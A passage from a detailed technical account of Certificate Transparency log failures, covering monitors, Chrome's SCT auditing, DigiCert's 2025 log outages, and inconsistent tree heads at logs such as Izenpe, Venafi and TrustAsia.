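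Google holds the SCTs for its own test certificates, so it knows what should appear in the log and when. If a log's database can't keep up, the test certificates will appear late along with everybody else's, and Monologue will detect the delay. But if a log loses one submission in a billion, Monologue probably won't detect it, because the lost submission is unlikely to be a test certificate.

The test certificates are an even weaker check on a dishonest operator. They all chain to Google's test root, so an operator who wanted to hide a certificate could recognise them and log every one on time.

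### Independent monitors

Other monitors check the same logs from elsewhere. SSLMate launched its monitor, Cert Spotter, in 2016 and made the core open source. Ayer (2018), in *Making Certificates Easier and Helping the Ecosystem*, claimed that Cert Spotter had detected misbehaviour that other monitors missed. He gave no examples there, but the mailing list has later cases in which he told operators about failures in their logs.

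In October 2024, Ayer told Sectigo that its log was merging certificates about 28 hours late (Ayer, 2024, *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*). Cert Spotter had first detected the log missing its deadline some 18 hours earlier, and Google had noticed the problem too. Stradling later wrote that Sectigo had been recording the relevant figures but had no effective alert on them, and had learned of the violation from Ayer's email. TrustAsia had alerts when its logs fell behind the following year, but none went off. TrustAsia was still merging certificates, but too slowly, and its measurements of the delay had frozen under the load.

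Cert Spotter could detect both failures because the late certificates eventually appeared with their original timestamps. If a certificate never appears, a monitor can't detect the failure by reading that log alone. It might come across the SCT by luck if somebody submits the finished certificate, with its embedded SCTs, to another log.

In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to check whether CT allows outsiders to blame the right party for a rogue certificate. They proved that it does if the monitor and the logs are honest. When the logs may be dishonest, Tamarin found a counterexample in which a CA issues a rogue certificate, a browser accepts it because of its SCTs, and a log hides the entry from the monitor. The monitor then has no grounds to blame either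 the CA or the log.

### SCT auditing

Browsers receive the SCTs that monitors lack. In principle, a browser could wait until the MMD has passed and then request an inclusion proof from the log. Ayer described several obstacles to this on his blog in January 2018. Logs could not handle requests from every browser, and each request would reveal to the log which site the user had visited. The browser would also have to store SCTs until it could check them, and an attacker could flood that store with harmless SCTs until the browser discarded the one that was evidence against the log.

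According to Treitz and Künnemann, no major browser they examined makes such checks, for privacy and efficiency reasons. Chrome instead uses SCT auditing: it sends Google a sample of the SCTs it encounters, and Google looks for them in the logs. Firefox and Safari have nothing comparable. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) explains that the sampling began in Chrome 90 with users of Enhanced Safe Browsing, Google's stricter protection against dangerous sites. Google then wanted to extend it to everyone who had not turned Safe Browsing off.

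Suppose a user with default settings visits example.com. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, Chrome does not audit the connection. In the remaining case:

1. Chrome picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random.
2. It looks for the SCT in a list of 1,024 popular ones that Google has already sent it. If the SCT is there, the check ends.
3. Otherwise it makes a lookup designed to hide the SCT among others, so that Google should not learn which site the user visited.
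4. If Google does not know the SCT but should, Chrome uploads it with the certificate and the name of the site.

Chris Thompson of the Chrome team gave most of these details in reply to Lehmkuhl (2024), *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. To protect privacy, a browser with default settings can only ever upload three such reports. With Enhanced Safe Browsing, Chrome skips the lookup and uploads the sampled certificates directly. According to DeBlasio's 2023 reply to Wang (2022), *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, Chrome audits nothing if the user has turned off Safe Browsing, and it never audits certificates from roots that someone has added to the device.

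The sampling rate determines which failures Google can expect to catch. If an attacker uses an unlogged certificate on 1,000 audited browsers, once each, the chance that Chrome samples at least one of those connections is about 10%. In an attack as large as the one on DigiNotar's victims, Google could expect about 30 samples if each of the 298,140 affected addresses were a copy of Chrome making a single connection. But an attacker who targets one journalist and makes a few dozen connections will almost certainly escape detection.

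DeBlasio acknowledged this to Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student in cryptography at MIT, writing that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for catching accidents. It has caught some, including the late merging in Sabre 2025h1. Google would have to raise the sampling rate by several orders of magnitude to make a real difference against targeted attacks, but privacy concerns prevent this. Lehmkuhl had pointed out that Google's privacy analysis ignored the popularity of websites. More than 95% of page loads go to the top million domains, so the lookup hides a user's site among far fewer plausible candidates than Google had assumed, only two by his estimate. DeBlasio agreed. He thought the leak was small at the current rate, but said that it ruled out sampling more often with the current method.

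In the most favourable result of the formal analysis, Treitz and Künnemann proved that SCT auditing removes the need to assume honest logs, but the proof covers only certificates that a browser reports to an honest auditor. Chrome reports very few of the certificates it sees, and the auditor belongs to Google, which also runs logs.

### The dispute of May 2026

If SCTs are hard to obtain, it matters whether a monitor can prove an MMD violation without one. In May 2026, Ayer found entries in a Pending log whose timestamps implied such a violation. He reported them on the Chromium issue tracker page for Google's applications for its own logs. The operator replied that it had never returned SCTs for these entries. Chrome's policy requires a log to include certificates "for which an SCT has been issued", so if the operator was right, it had not broken the rule.

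Under RFC 6962, each timestamped entry corresponds to an SCT. In a mailing-list post, *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, Ayer (2026) argued that an operator who signs an STH covering such an entry asserts that the SCT exists, so the signature on the STH is as good as one on the SCT itself. Ayer had the STH, while the operator's denial was only a statement, and he wrote that in CT "we don't trust the word of log operators".

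Philippe Boneff replied the same day with the evidence as he understood it. Entry 58,472,862 had a timestamp more than one MMD earlier than the previous entry's. A log adds entries in order, so this one had apparently received the higher-numbered certificate first but added it after its deadline.

Boneff agreed that this looked suspicious and that an STH shows the log can issue SCTs for all the entries it covers. But he did not think the same reasoning applied to the timestamps. The logs in question merge a certificate before they return its SCT. Suppose such a log has an MMD of one minute. A submission arrives at 12:00:00 and receives that timestamp, but the log is overloaded and does not merge the certificate until 12:01:30. The CA gets its SCT only after that, if it is still waiting. No browser could have accepted the certificate in those 90 seconds, because the SCT did not yet exist.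 By Ayer's test, the log has still violated its MMD.

Boneff suggested that for logs that merge first, a missing entry is closer to an availability problem than to an MMD violation in the original sense. He did not want to abolish the MMD for them, because making an entry available everywhere at once is hard. He also asked whether Ayer had ever held an STH that should have covered the entry while the entry was unavailable, which would have been a different and more serious finding.

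Boneff is right about the harm if the log merges the certificate before it returns the SCT, but outsiders cannot verify this. In DeBlasio's 2025 thread about Chrome's rules for static-ct-api, McPherrin noted that a log with this interface must fix an entry's position before returning the SCT but could publish the new tree later. Boneff mentioned that operators who use the log program TesseraCT can turn off the component that makes it wait. If a log returned the SCT at 12:00:01 and merged the certificate at 12:01:30, its tree would look the same as that of the log in the example. A rule that excused one log would have to excuse the other unless somebody produced the SCT.

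Ayer had another reason for treating the timestamps as proof, and Boneff's reply did not address it. When Chrome stops trusting a CA, it can set a cut-off date, SCTNotAfter, and still accept certificates whose earliest SCT is older than that. This spares sites that already have certificates. The certificates' own dates would be a poor basis for the rule, since the distrusted CA writes them. But relying on SCTs lets the CA evade the ban with the help of a single dishonest log.

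Suppose the cut-off date is 1 June. On 10 June the CA issues a new certificate, and a log provides an SCT timestamped 31 May. Chrome goes by the earliest SCT, so it accepts the certificate. If the log leaves the certificate out, it has an unincorporated SCT. If it includes the certificate with the false timestamp, the entry dated 31 May appears among entries from 10 June, where any monitor can spot it.

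If only an SCT counted as proof, the operator could say that it had never issued one for that entry. The monitor could resubmit the certificate to get an SCT, but the log could return a different one with the true date. Ayer mentioned other ways to detect backdating, such as comparing a log's entries with those of other logs, but he considered them harder to do and easier to dispute. He had begun auditing timestamps because of SCTNotAfter.

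He objected to the precedent but did not ask Google to reject the log, since the delay was short and the operator had already made changes. Even if browsers accept his argument, a log can backdate an SCT by less than its MMD without leaving this kind of evidence. That limit is almost 24 hours for most logs that follow RFC 6962 and less than a minute for logs that use static-ct-api.

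## Which logs failed to publish certificates on time, or at all?

Sixteen of the 23 failures in Ayer's tally were unincorporated SCTs, MMD violations or multi-day outages. Ayer's slides give the years of most of these failures but not the logs' names. Posts on Chrome's CT policy mailing list identify many of the logs.

The table also includes logs that failed while Google was still testing them, and outages that may have been too short for Ayer to count. Each date is when the failure happened or became known. Blank cells mark unconfirmed details.

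| Log | Operator | Date | Failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First WoSign log | WoSign | April 2016 | Uptime below 99% | Google refused the application |
| Certly.IO | Certly | April 2016 | Uptime below 99% | Disqualified |
| Aviator | Google | October 2016 | Late merging | Later ReadOnly |
| StartCom | StartCom | December 2017 | At least 87 unincorporated SCTs, other certificates late | Disqualified |
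| Second WoSign log | WoSign | December 2017 | At least 18 unincorporated SCTs | Disqualified |
| GDCA Log 1 | GDCA | August 2018 | Three known unincorporated SCTs | Google refused the application |
| CNNIC | CNNIC | | | Retired by October 2019 |
| Mammoth, Sabre | Sectigo | Between late 2018 and early 2020 | Outages, Sabre's uptime below 99% | Stayed recognised |
| | | 2022 | Multi-day outage | |
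| | | 2023 | Multi-day outage | |
| Three logs | | 2023 | Multi-week outage | |
| Nessie2023 | DigiCert | August 2023 | Unincorporated SCTs | Retired |
| | | 2024 | Unincorporated SCT | Permanently withdrawn |
| Sabre2025h1 | Sectigo | October 2024 | Late merging | Completed its term |
| Sphinx2025h1, Wyvern2025h1 | DigiCert | March 2025 | Merging late by days | Retired |
| Nessie2025 | DigiCert | March 2025 | Unincorporated SCTs | Retired |
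| Yeti2025 | DigiCert | April to July 2025 | Overload, then "unrecoverable errors" | Retired |
| CT2025A, CT2025B | TrustAsia | July 2025 | Late merging | Stayed recognised |
| Mammoth and Sabre shards | Sectigo | July 2025 | Poor availability | |
| A Pending log | | May 2026 | Disputed MMD violation | |

### Logs that were offline too often

On 1 April 2016, Sleevi announced for the Chrome team that Chrome would stop recognising the Certly.IO log on 15 April because its uptime had fallen below the required 99% (*Upcoming CT Log Removal*, 2016). He did not accuse Certly of losing or delaying a certificate. The same evening, he rejected the CA WoSign's application to add a log, also because the log's uptime was below 99% (*Pending CT Log Disqualification*, 2016).

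Google's published log list did not yet have a field for disqualification dates. Sleevi explained that Chromium's source code was the official record, and he entered Certly's date there in *Mark the Certly.io log as disqualified, as of April 15 2016*.

Chrome still counted Certly's older embedded SCTs towards the number a certificate needs, so Eran Messeri of Google wanted auditors to keep checking them. If Certly proved to have omitted certificates, he thought it might be sensible to distrust the log completely, except for precertificates already extracted from it. Sleevi thought this unnecessary because every certificate also needed an SCT from a log that Chrome still trusted, and that log provided the assurance. Messeri conceded that his concern was theoretical, but twenty months later Chrome had to decide what to do with the old SCTs of a log that had demonstrably lost certificates.

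Other logs kept their status after similar outages. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) reports outages of two Sectigo logs, Mammoth and Sabre, with Sabre's uptime falling below 99%. Both logs were and remained Usable in Chrome and on Apple devices. The researchers requested each log's list of roots every hour, whereas Google then measured uptime by requesting STHs, so Google may have recorded higher uptime for the same log.

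The longest outages came later. Ayer lists an outage of several days in 2022, another in 2023, and a third, also in 2023, that kept three logs offline for weeks. In each case the operator was slow to recover a database. His slides do not show which of these outages were fatal.

### Certificates that never appeared

In late 2017 Google began comparing the SCTs that websites presented with the contents of the logs. On 12 December, Sleevi (2017) reported in *StartCom Log misbehaving* that a log run by the CA StartCom had never included some certificates and had included others long after the deadline. StartCom had not published an incident report. That evening it announced that the log would stop accepting certificates in 24 hours.

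Brendan McMillion of Cloudflare soon reported that two of the 2,170 finished certificates he had submitted to StartCom's log over the previous three weeks were missing, about one in a thousand. Ayer checked every embedded SCT he could find in public logs and identified 85 precertificates that StartCom had failed to include. The two sets do not overlap, so the log had lost at least 87 submissions.

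Sleevi said the SCTs left no doubt that the log had failed, unlike in arguments about uptime. He still proposed that Chrome keep counting the log's older SCTs, as it had with Certly's. Kurt Roeckx replied that he did not trust a log that failed to include certificates, but he accepted the plan as long as each certificate also had an SCT from a log he did trust. The certificates at risk were those whose only SCTs came from StartCom and Google's Aviator. Chrome no longer treated Aviator as current, and Aviator's merge delay had reached 26.2 hours in October 2016 (Google, 2016).

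Three days after Sleevi's report, Edgecombe (2017), in *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD*, described a similar failure. Edgecombe ran a monitor that let anyone submit SCTs for checking. Someone had anonymously sent it an SCT from WoSign's second log, dated 21 September 2016. The log had 7,770,737 entries by then, and none matched. Two Google logs had included the same certificate. Ayer's audit found 17 more certificates missing from the WoSign log.

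WoSign, by then renamed WoTrus, thought that either somebody had stolen the key and signed the SCTs or the log program had failed. It said it had checked its servers and ruled out theft. After reading the source code, it concluded that submissions had been lost on their way into etcd, the database where the program stored new entries, and it installed a newer version of etcd. Sleevi asked how WoTrus could rule out a stolen key if it had no records from the time. Kane York noted that most of the missing certificates dated from December 2016 and January 2017, although the old version of etcd had been available since April 2015. A bug in etcd would not by itself explain why the losses were concentrated in two months.

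O'Brien (2018), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, found that WoTrus had not established the scope of the failure or given enough assurance that it would not recur. Chrome disqualified the log from 12 February 2018. The next day, Percival (2018) added disqualification dates for both logs to Chromium's code in *Set disqualification date for Wosign and StartCom CT logs*.

A few months later the Chinese CA GDCA lost certificates during routine maintenance. Its two logs had just passed Google's monitoring, but GDCA had not added all the roots it had promised to accept until the monitoring was over. On 16 August 2018 it added 525 of them to GDCA Log 1. GDCA later published this timeline:

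- 09:33: an administrator adds the roots.
- 09:43: two submissions arrive. The log updates its tree, as it does every ten minutes, but finds no new entries.
- 09:47: the administrator restarts the log.
- 09:53: the next update is due, but the two submissions have disappeared.

McMillion (2018), in *Un-incorporated SCTs from GDCA1*, reported the two missing certificates on 18 August and a third six days later. Pierre Phaneuf, who knew the log program well, did not understand how a restart could lose data. The program was supposed to store each submission in etcd, a separate program, before it returned an SCT. GDCA replied that it did not use etcd and ran a single copy of the log program with SQLite, a database kept in one file. Phaneuf then asked whether GDCA's version had the option `i_know_stand_alone_mode_can_lose_data`.

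GDCA's earlier log ran on an etcd cluster, a safer arrangement, but it had low uptime and missed the MMD for one certificate. People GDCA consulted suggested that standalone mode might work better, so GDCA switched. This led to data loss, a worse problem than low uptime. In November O'Brien announced that Chrome would not recognise Log 1, and GDCA withdrew Log 2. Log 1 had only about 13,000 entries in September, so its size did not cause the failure.

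Korzhitskii and Carlsson noticed that duplicates appeared in the root lists of both GDCA logs at the time of the failure. They suggested duplicates might be a sign of poor management. But they also found some in DigiCert's lists, and DigiCert did not consider them serious.

Ayer counted one unincorporated SCT in 2017 and two in 2018. StartCom and the second WoSign log probably account for two of the three. The third could be GDCA Log 1 or the log of the Chinese internet registry CNNIC. McMillion mentioned in August 2018 that CNNIC's log had returned to a good state, and Korzhitskii and Carlsson listed it as retired in 2019.

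The failure of DigiCert's Nessie2023 was much shorter. Thompson (2023), in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2023*, traced all the known missing certificates to a single half-hour, from 19:00 to 19:30 GMT on 1 August 2023. Chrome's SCT auditing and Cloudflare's monitoring independently detected the failure on 6 August, four days after the deadline for including the certificates. Ayer supplied further examples of missing certificates, but nobody could compile a complete list because the log had no record of them. Chrome retired the log on 25 August.

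A further case followed in 2024, when a corrupted database led to an unincorporated SCT, according to Ayer.

### DigiCert, March 2025

DigiCert had four families of logs in 2025. Yeti and Nessie ran on DigiCert's own software with a Cassandra database, and each had one shard for the whole year. The newer Sphinx and Wyvern ran on Trillian, Google's open-source log software, with a MariaDB database, and each had two shards, one for each half of the year. DigiCert therefore had four logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2025, and it lost three of them in March.

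At 22:36 UTC on 17 March, Google emailed DigiCert about missed MMDs. The message took more than 19 hours to reach the site reliability engineers who looked after the logs. Late on 18 March, they reported that they had found no major problem. On the evening of 19 March they examined the database, and an hour later the servers of Sphinx2025h1 and Wyvern2025h1 began to crash.

The crashes happened when a log server opened so many connections to its MariaDB database that the database blocked it. Requests to the log then failed, and restarting the server alone did not help because the block was still in place. Engineers could get the log working again for a while by clearing the block with one command and restarting the server. DigiCert's timeline shows them doing this on seven of the eight days from 19 to 26 March.

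They also gave the logs faster storage. On 21 March they raised Wyvern2025h1's allowance from 6,000 to 12,000 disk reads and writes per second (IOPS), and the log used all of it. On 25 March they raised it again to 18,000, but usage stayed at 12,000 because the machine running the database could not use the faster disks.

Requests to submit finished certificates rose about twelvefold on Wyvern2025h1 around 19 March and about ninefold on Sphinx2025h1, where they doubled again on 23 March. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, told the mailing list that somebody was submitting certificates in bulk and that DigiCert had not set a rate limit. CAs usually obtain their SCTs by submitting precertificates, so DigiCert could have slowed this traffic without delaying most new certificates. But the surge cannot explain the whole failure, because Google had reported missed deadlines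 two days before the surge began.

Blevins first told the list about the slow logs on 25 March. Two days later, DeBlasio wrote that Chrome's SCT auditing was regularly finding violations in both logs, and asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates. DigiCert did so that day. The logs' error rates returned to normal, but auditing kept finding many certificates not yet in the trees. On 31 March, DeBlasio announced in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (2025) that Chrome would retire both logs from 14 April. DigiCert later acknowledged that it had missed deadlines by several days.

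Ayer's tally contains no fatal MMD violations, so he must have classified this case differently. He mentions a multi-day outage of two logs in 2025, which could be this one or an outage at Sectigo that summer. Either way, late merging contributed to the loss of Sphinx2025h1 and Wyvern2025h1, so "nonfatal" in his table does not mean a log can safely miss its deadlines for days.

Nessie2025's Cassandra database became overloaded at about 880 million entries. Its storage was set to 10,000 IOPS, and DigiCert later calculated that it had needed at least 20,000. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert said the overload caused many database timeouts, which the log software could not handle correctly. The errors were constant from 27 March, and DigiCert then found certificates that had been waiting several days to be added to the tree.

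On the night of 31 March, Blevins told the list that entries appeared to be missing and recommended retiring the log. Chrome's auditing had found several SCTs without matching entries. Chrome retired the log from 15 April, as announced in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025).

Chrome's two-operator rule limited the damage, because no compliant certificate relied on DigiCert alone. But many certificates now depended on a single log elsewhere.

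### Alerts without action

DigiCert's monitoring system sent alerts about Nessie2025 headed "High CT Log Latency" between 20 and 30 March. Nobody acted on them until 31 March, two weeks after Google's email. DigiCert found that it had defined the alert poorly and had not documented how to respond to it.

Other alerts never went off because their thresholds were too high. One was for I/O wait, the share of time that processors spend waiting for the disk. DigiCert considered anything above 10% a sign of slow storage, but the critical threshold was 70%. Processor use regularly exceeded 70%, but this counted only as a warning because the alert threshold was 80%.

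In its first report on Nessie, DigiCert said its staff probably failed to act because of "alert fatigue, gaps in knowledge/training, and lack of clear ownership". Alert fatigue means that people who receive many alerts stop responding to them. In a second report, which it called a Correction of Errors, DigiCert added that its site reliability engineers were responsible for monitoring the logs and responding to problems, but were not familiar with the CT software or its alerts.

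DigiCert had also planned for too little growth. It sized the databases based on the previous year's logs, although new entries had since begun arriving 2 to 2.5 times as fast. DigiCert attributed the growth partly to shorter certificate lifetimes, which make site owners renew more often. Nessie had always been smaller than Yeti, so DigiCert gave it fewer resources.

Blevins sent the first reports on 1 April, but they did not reach the list until 3 April, because he had used an address that was not subscribed. The Correction of Errors followed a few hours later. The reports disagree on several points:

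| | First reports | Correction of Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Nessie's problems | 8 March | 3 March |
| Start of Sphinx's and Wyvern's problems | 19 March in the description, 20 March in the timeline | 15 March, critical from 17 March |
| Cause of Sphinx's and Wyvern's failures | An unknown trigger that opened too many connections; machines possibly too small | Mainly too few IOPS, as for Nessie |

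The Correction of Errors is also internally inconsistent. It dates the first error to 3 March but the incident to 8 to 31 March. It dates the missed MMDs to between 26 and 31 March, but its timeline lists Google's email about missed MMDs under 17 March. DigiCert also gave different sizes for Nessie's database cluster, six servers in the first report and nine in a message from Rowley.

The disagreement about causes matters most for preventing another failure. Too few IOPS is a plausible explanation for Nessie2025, but it does not fit Wyvern2025h1 as well, since that log could not use the extra IOPS it received. The second report omits the unknown trigger mentioned in the first, with no sign that DigiCert had found it. DigiCert ordered larger machines for its remaining 2025 shards and all its 2026 shards. These would at least have removed the bottleneck its engineers had measured. The corrective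 actions do not include the rate limit that Blevins had promised.

DigiCert's other remedies were meant to improve how its staff responded to incidents. It lowered the alert thresholds to 70% for processor use and 10% for I/O wait, planned to train at least five more engineers, and decided to make one product manager responsible for communicating with Chrome and other outsiders. Rowley promised a reply to any incident report within an hour and, where possible, a solution within a day.

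O'Brien, replying for Chrome, welcomed the detailed reports but saw several preventable delays. He advised all operators to stop accepting certificates as soon as they notice or expect a serious failure, because pausing submissions does far less harm than breaking the promise to publish a certificate on time. Rowley wrote that the idea was new to him but made complete sense. If DigiCert had stopped submissions to Sphinx2025h1 and Wyvern2025h1 when Google's email arrived on 17 March, the logs would have had ten fewer days of new SCTs to fulfil.

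### Yeti2025

Only Yeti2025 was left to take certificates expiring in the first half of the year. It used the same software as Nessie2025 and had reached 1.25 billion entries, but DigiCert had tested the software only up to a billion. Rowley said the log was healthy for now. Its database cluster had twelve servers and 20,000 IOPS, and the previous year's Yeti log had ended just short of 1.5 billion entries. But DigiCert thought Yeti2025 might fail too, and asked the list when to shut it down.

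Ayer suggested making the log ReadOnly until all its certificates had expired, so that their SCTs would remain fully valid. DeBlasio also wanted to close it soon. But closing it immediately would have left DigiCert with no logging capacity for the first half of 2025, and new shards take about 100 days to become Usable. A replacement started on 1 April would have been ready around 10 July, after every certificate in its range had expired. DeBlasio hoped Yeti2025 would last until 1 July.

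On 29 April, DigiCert's Yeti2025 log had database timeouts and a growing backlog of certificates, according to *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (Blevins, 2025). Most of the load came from monitors downloading entries. DigiCert raised the storage to 30,000 IOPS without success, then stopped accepting certificates, and finally blocked downloads briefly so that the log could catch up. It reopened the log that evening.

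Ayer objected within twenty minutes. He was getting errors and waiting 15 seconds or more for responses, and could download only 30 entries per second. At that speed, a new monitor would have needed about 16 months to download the log. He warned that new submissions would create backlogs for monitors and eventually cause an MMD violation. DigiCert then stopped accepting certificates again.

Rick Roos of DigiCert explained that downloads were competing for the same disks as the program that added new certificates to the tree. When DigiCert blocked downloads, the program cleared its backlog, and when downloads resumed, the backlog grew again. DigiCert wanted to add twelve servers to the cluster, but Cassandra accepts only one new server at a time, and each could take up to a day. Roos asked whether the browsers would tolerate twelve days without submissions. Matt Palmer pointed him to a passage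 in Chrome's policy that encourages operators to prioritize including certificates on time over accepting new ones.

Other operators suggested keeping copies of old entries outside the database, and Roos said DigiCert would do so. Ayer doubted that the log was worth reopening. Fewer CAs were issuing certificates that expired before July, and those expiring later could go to DigiCert's Sphinx and Wyvern shards for the second half of the year.

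The new servers took two days instead of twelve. Roos was reluctant to reopen the log if browsers might reject its SCTs, so he first asked for guidance. Acer replied that Chrome had no concerns, and DigiCert resumed accepting certificates on 2 May. The log had been closed to submissions for about three days, roughly ten times what a 99% uptime requirement allows in a month, but Chrome did not retire it for this.

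In the meantime, DigiCert had no log that could accept certificates expiring in the first half of 2025, so CAs had to use other operators' logs for them.

Yeti2025 lasted until a few days after that half-year ended. On 9 July, Chrome announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that the log had encountered "unrecoverable errors" and set 24 July as the last date for qualifying SCTs. The first-half certificates had expired by then. For those expiring later in 2025, DigiCert still had the two newer shards, but it had lost both logs that ran on its own software.

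### After DigiCert

Sectigo had database trouble that same month. It had planned to close its Mammoth and Sabre shards once their successors, Elephant and Tiger, became Usable. According to the thread *Improving Sectigo's RFC6962 logs and introducing CF_CTile* (2025), it now considered moving the old shards from MariaDB to PostgreSQL and keeping them in service. Ayer preferred whichever option restored availability sooner. Tiger would not be Usable in Chrome for another 70 days, which he thought was too long to leave the old shards as they were. A few days later, Cert Spotter detected late merging at TrustAsia, another case of a log accepting certificates faster than it could add them to its tree.

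In October, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced clearer rules on how operators should detect and respond to incidents, and more information about how Chrome judges their severity.

The known cases from 2026 are milder, and include a slowdown of Tuscolo2026h2 and the late timestamps that Ayer found in a Pending log. The closure of DigiCert's old logs for 2024 and 2025 was not a failure. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, announced that they would go offline on 4 June, after their certificates had expired and they had published their final tree heads. Valsorda asked him to archive the shards for the second half of 2025 first, since they were the only ones not yet in a public archive.

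## Which logs signed inconsistent records or lost control of their keys?

Six of the 16 fatal failures in Ayer's tally damaged a log's signed record or exposed its key: four inconsistent signed tree heads (STHs), one inconsistent entry and one key compromise. Posts on Chrome's mailing list identify the logs in five of these cases:

| Log | Operator | Date of failure | What went wrong | Chrome withdrew recognition |
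|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izenpe | Izenpe | May 2016 | A test log used the same key | 30 May 2016 |
| Venafi | Venafi | February 2017 | A server restored an outdated backup | 28 March 2017 |
| CT2 | DigiCert | May 2020 | An attack may have exposed the key | 19 May 2020 |
| Log2020, Log2021 | TrustAsia | November 2020 | A test machine joined the production system | 1 December 2020 |
| Yeti2022 | DigiCert | June 2021 | One bit of a hash changed | 21 July 2021 |
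| Unnamed | | | Probably also a changed bit | |

### Izenpe's shared key

The Spanish CA Izenpe used the same key for its test log and for a production log that Chrome recognised. Edgecombe (2016) reported this on 14 May in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*. Browsers recognise a log only by its key, so they could not tell the two apart. Edgecombe had submitted a certificate to the test log and received an SCT dated 10 May. Chrome would have accepted this SCT as the production log's promise to include the certificate, but four days later the certificate was still only in the test log. Fewer people were likely to monitor a test log, so an attacker could have used it to get a valid SCT for a certificate that few would see.

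Iñigo Barreira of Izenpe explained that some customers had been unable to connect to the production log for their tests. Izenpe had set up the second log for development certificates, then added a few production roots at customers' request. He admitted that sharing the key was wrong and said Izenpe had shut down the test log. By his count, the mistake affected one precertificate, for a test domain that no longer resolved. Matt Palmer replied that the real problem was that valid SCTs existed without entries in the log.

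Ayer confirmed that one key was signing two separate trees. Anyone could collect two validly signed tree heads that no consistency proof would connect. Izenpe could truthfully say that they came from different logs, but Ayer wrote that accepting this defence "would render CT worthless". A dishonest operator who had shown two people different histories could make the same claim.

Sleevi announced that Chrome would stop recognising Izenpe's log on 30 May because it had presented two conflicting views of its tree. The year and cause match the first inconsistent STH in Ayer's list. Stradling noted that the draft successor to RFC 6962 already prohibited two logs from sharing a key pair. Sleevi invited Izenpe to apply again with a new key.

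### Venafi's backup

Venafi, a company that sells software for managing certificates, ran its log on Amazon's cloud and kept backups in Amazon's storage service, S3. On 28 February 2017 S3 had a long outage. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported the consequences the same day, and Venafi published this timeline, in GMT:

- 17:36: the log makes its last successful backup.
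- 17:38: backups begin to fail, while the log keeps adding certificates.
- 18:42: the log publishes an STH for a tree of 90,167 entries.
- 18:55: Amazon's automatic scaling system shuts down the server.
- 22:22: a replacement server loads the 17:36 backup and signs a tree of 90,161 entries.
- 22:23: the wrong STH becomes public.
- 22:25: Venafi notices and stops the server.
- 22:32: with the correct data restored, the log publishes a new STH for the 90,167 entries.

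The two trees were inconsistent because the replacement server put the newest certificates in a different order. Four certificates at positions 90,157 to 90,160 in the wrong tree are at positions 90,160, 90,161, 90,163 and 90,165 in the correct one. As a simplified example, suppose a log first signs a tree of C1, C2 and C4, and then one of C1, C2, C3 and C4. No certificate is lost, but the third certificate changes from C4 to C3. If the outdated backup had only led the server to sign a shorter version of the same tree, a consistency proof would still have connected the two.

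Ben Laurie argued against disqualifying Venafi's log. He thought the log had met the intent of the system, though not its exact rules, if Venafi could show that everything in the wrong tree was also in the correct one. In his view, monitors could ignore the one bad STH.

Ayer reported that his own monitor, Cert Spotter, had received it and was rejecting every new entry from Venafi because the entries no longer led to the root hash it expected. By its records, the log had issued over 1,000 SCTs for certificates that were absent from the tree. A monitor that did not check root hashes was worse off, because it would continue from where it had stopped without detecting that it had missed the certificates now at the disputed positions. To recover, a monitor would have to go back to an STH from before the split, but the self-hosted version of Cert Spotter did not keep old STHs.

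While the list was still discussing this, the log failed again. On 13 March its backup program recorded the name of a new backup before it had finished uploading the file. A replacement server could not find the file, so it started with an empty database and signed a tree of size zero. Martijn Croonen's monitor had previously recorded 91,945 entries. An append-only log must not shrink, even though every tree is technically consistent with an empty one.

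The next day Sleevi (2017), in *Upcoming Log Removal*, announced that Chrome would drop Venafi's log from 28 March. His *Disqualify the Venafi CT Log* made the cut-off retroactive by setting Chrome to discount SCTs that Venafi issued after 18:42 on 28 February. He had already said on 8 March that 1,006 certificates might fail as a result. He also praised Venafi's detailed disclosures, which allowed outsiders to account for the reordered certificates.

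### TrustAsia's test machine

TrustAsia, a Chinese CA, damaged two logs while trying to make them more reliable. In October 2020 its production system had unexplained failures in etcd, which its front-end servers used to find the log servers. To reproduce the failures, TrustAsia cloned the production system and ran stress tests on the clone. On 4 November it added a machine to the test system but gave the machine the production etcd address and did not isolate it from the production network. The production front end then sent some requests to a test log server, which stored the data in the test database.

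The software would normally have prevented this mix-up. Al Cutter of Google explained in the thread that every tree has an ID, and that a log server returns an error if a request contains an unknown ID. But TrustAsia's test database was a copy of the production database, so its trees had the same IDs.

In *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, Ayer (2020) reported evidence that Log2021 had signed inconsistent signed tree heads (STHs). At 12:21:03 UTC on 4 November, the log signed a tree of 228,935 entries, and a third of a second later it signed one of 454,600. Kurt Roeckx, who collected STHs, found from his records that the log had reached the smaller size two weeks earlier. The smaller tree's root differed from the one Ayer's monitor had calculated for the log's first 228,935 entries, so the smaller tree could not be an earlier version of the larger one.

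TrustAsia's test traffic had averaged 36,000 submissions a minute, and its production servers had begun to report too many database connections. TrustAsia mistook this for a burst of ordinary requests, restarted a server and upgraded the database. It found the misconnected machine on the evening of 5 November, after Ayer's report. In its published timeline, the machine went online at about 21:40 China time on 4 November, but the log had already signed the short tree at 20:21, so the timeline does not fully explain the failure.

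Google retired both TrustAsia logs. O'Brien (2020), in *Retiring TrustAsia Log2020 and Log2021*, expected little disruption because neither log had become Usable, and he invited TrustAsia to replace the 2021 log. The replacement passed Google's monitoring and became Qualified in May 2021 (O'Brien, 2021, *Add new TrustAsia CT2021 CT Log as Qualified*).

### One bit in Yeti2022

DigiCert's Yeti2022 lost its recognition because of a single wrong bit among the 256 in one hash. In the four-certificate tree from the start, where b is the hash of C2, g combines a and b, and the root combines g and h, the error would work like this:

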